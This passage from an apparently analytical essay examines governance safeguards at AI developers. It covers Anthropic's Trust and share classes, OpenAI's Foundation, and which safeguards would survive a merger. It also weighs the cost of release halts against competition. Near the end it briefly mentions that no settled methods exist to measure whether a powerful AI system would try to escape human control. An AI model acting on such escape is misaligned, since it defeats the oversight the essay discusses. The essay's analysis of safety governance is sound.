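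It is harder to say who can remove the Trust. The charter lets stockholders convert the Trust's special share only with its consent. But under Anthropic's original terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. The details were in a trust agreement that was still unpublished in early October.

The November listing kept the Trust's majority and balanced it with voting control for the co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that control comes from a single special share held by a company the co-founders own. The share also lets them elect the remaining directors. Other employees get a special class of stock that votes on limited matters. Only one of the five classes of common stock was for sale to the public, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from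 Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

The founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, so these terms protect against impatient investors more than against founders who change their minds. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

OpenAI's Foundation can replace the company's entire board, which gives it more direct power than Anthropic's Trust. It also made promises to two attorneys general, who can object if it breaks them. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a financial conflict of interest, because it relies on its shares in the company to fund its charitable work and a safety halt could reduce that income.

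### How to recognise a safeguard that works

Each mechanism would have to produce a result that somebody powerful disliked. The table suggests what to look for and what a company could mistake for it.

| Mechanism | Good evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Safety engineers block a launch that executives wanted, until the engineers agree | Executives announce a pause they had already planned |
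| Protected safety head | The person opposes a launch and is still in the post after a change of chief executive | A long term with no disputes |
| Selection and apprenticeship | Newcomers trained beside veterans find more deliberately planted faults than other newcomers | High scores on a training quiz |
| Certification and audits | An auditor withdraws approval after a change, and the company takes the system out of use | A yearly report on last year's model |
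| Informed regulator or customer | Its own tests find a serious fault that the company missed | It repeats the company's tests |
| Protected reporting | People outside the safety teams report hazards and later get promoted as often as colleagues | A hotline that nobody uses |
| Ownership terms | Directors chosen by a trust block something that founders and investors both want | A trust that has never disagreed with management |

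An AI company could run the test of newcomers within a few months. Most of the other tests depend on a real dispute, and companies keep many disputes secret.

### If the company is sold

Suppose an AI developer has all of these safeguards: a trust chooses most of its directors, safety engineers can veto releases, the safety head has a five-year contract, and outside evaluators have a two-year agreement. A larger technology company then offers to buy it through an ordinary merger under Delaware law, which governs most big American companies.

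The safeguards are strongest before the deal closes. The directors must approve the merger before stockholders vote, so a board majority chosen by the trust can reject it. If the developer is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, its directors can weigh the public benefit against the price. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify its Trust before a majority of its shares changes hands or it transfers a sufficiently capable model.

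Once the merger closes, the buyer owns every share, so it can appoint a new board the same day and can end the public benefit status with its own vote. Even if it keeps that status, nobody else can sue over how directors balance profit against the public good, because only stockholders with a large enough holding can bring that suit and the buyer is the only stockholder.

| Safeguard | Could the buyer drop it within a month? | What would make it last |
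|---|---|---|
| Trust's right to choose directors | Yes, it normally ends with the merger | A separate contract that an outside body can enforce |
| Engineers' veto over releases | Yes, by a vote of the new board | A law or regulator's order that names the office |
| Safety head's five-year term | Yes, by paying off the contract | A legal limit on early dismissal |
| Safety framework | Mostly, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Legal minimum standards |
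| Outside evaluators | It could narrow their access quickly and let the agreement expire | A legal duty to admit them |
| EU code of practice | It could withdraw its signature, but the AI Act would still apply | Already partly law |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reports | No | Already law |
| Promises to an attorney general | Not without the official's consent or a court fight | Clear terms and an official who keeps watch |
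| Experienced staff | It could dismiss them, and they could resign | Leaving the unit separate, with work they want to do |

Only obligations to outsiders reliably survive a merger. The trust should therefore demand, in exchange for its consent, a contract that gives an outside body money, access to information and the right to sue. No such body could enforce the conditions that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google.

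A buyer might also avoid the merger vote. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. A trust with advance notice of model transfers could object to the licence, but a company's share structure can't prevent its employees from taking jobs elsewhere.

### The case against transfer

The strongest practical objection is that when a developer delays a model, a less careful rival may release one first, whereas the Navy could stop a submarine without a competitor launching one in its place. Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of a rival and halts its next model for three months. The rival then releases the same capability two months later than the careful developer would have, and may have checked it less. The careful developer also loses revenue it could have spent on safety research, and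 users go without whatever good its model would have done.

This is a strong argument against long halts by a single company, but a much weaker one against holding a model for three days to repeat a test. Governments could also reduce the problem by imposing the same rule on every developer. Anthropic's leaders seem to prefer this. Mowshowitz reads their filing as saying that they won't slow frontier development alone, and White's letter mentions Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law wouldn't bind rivals in countries that didn't adopt it.

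Faster progress also makes reviews less useful, because auditors who work at the same speed as before will increasingly describe models that a company has already replaced. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved as much during the eleven-week assessment as they once would have in about 22 weeks.

Cotra, who works at METR herself, raises a more basic concern that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A SUBSAFE engineer who rejects a weld can cite a rule, but an AI engineer who rejects a model may have only a judgement that equally qualified colleagues dispute. Giving that person a veto could produce arbitrary decisions, and executives would have a fair reason to take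 it away.

The Navy revised its first submarine-safety rules many times. An authority can start with poor standards and improve them, provided that the people who want to launch don't also control the revisions. Navy engineers could see why earlier parts had failed, but METR's best evidence about Anthropic is confidential, so engineers at other companies can't use it to write a better rule.
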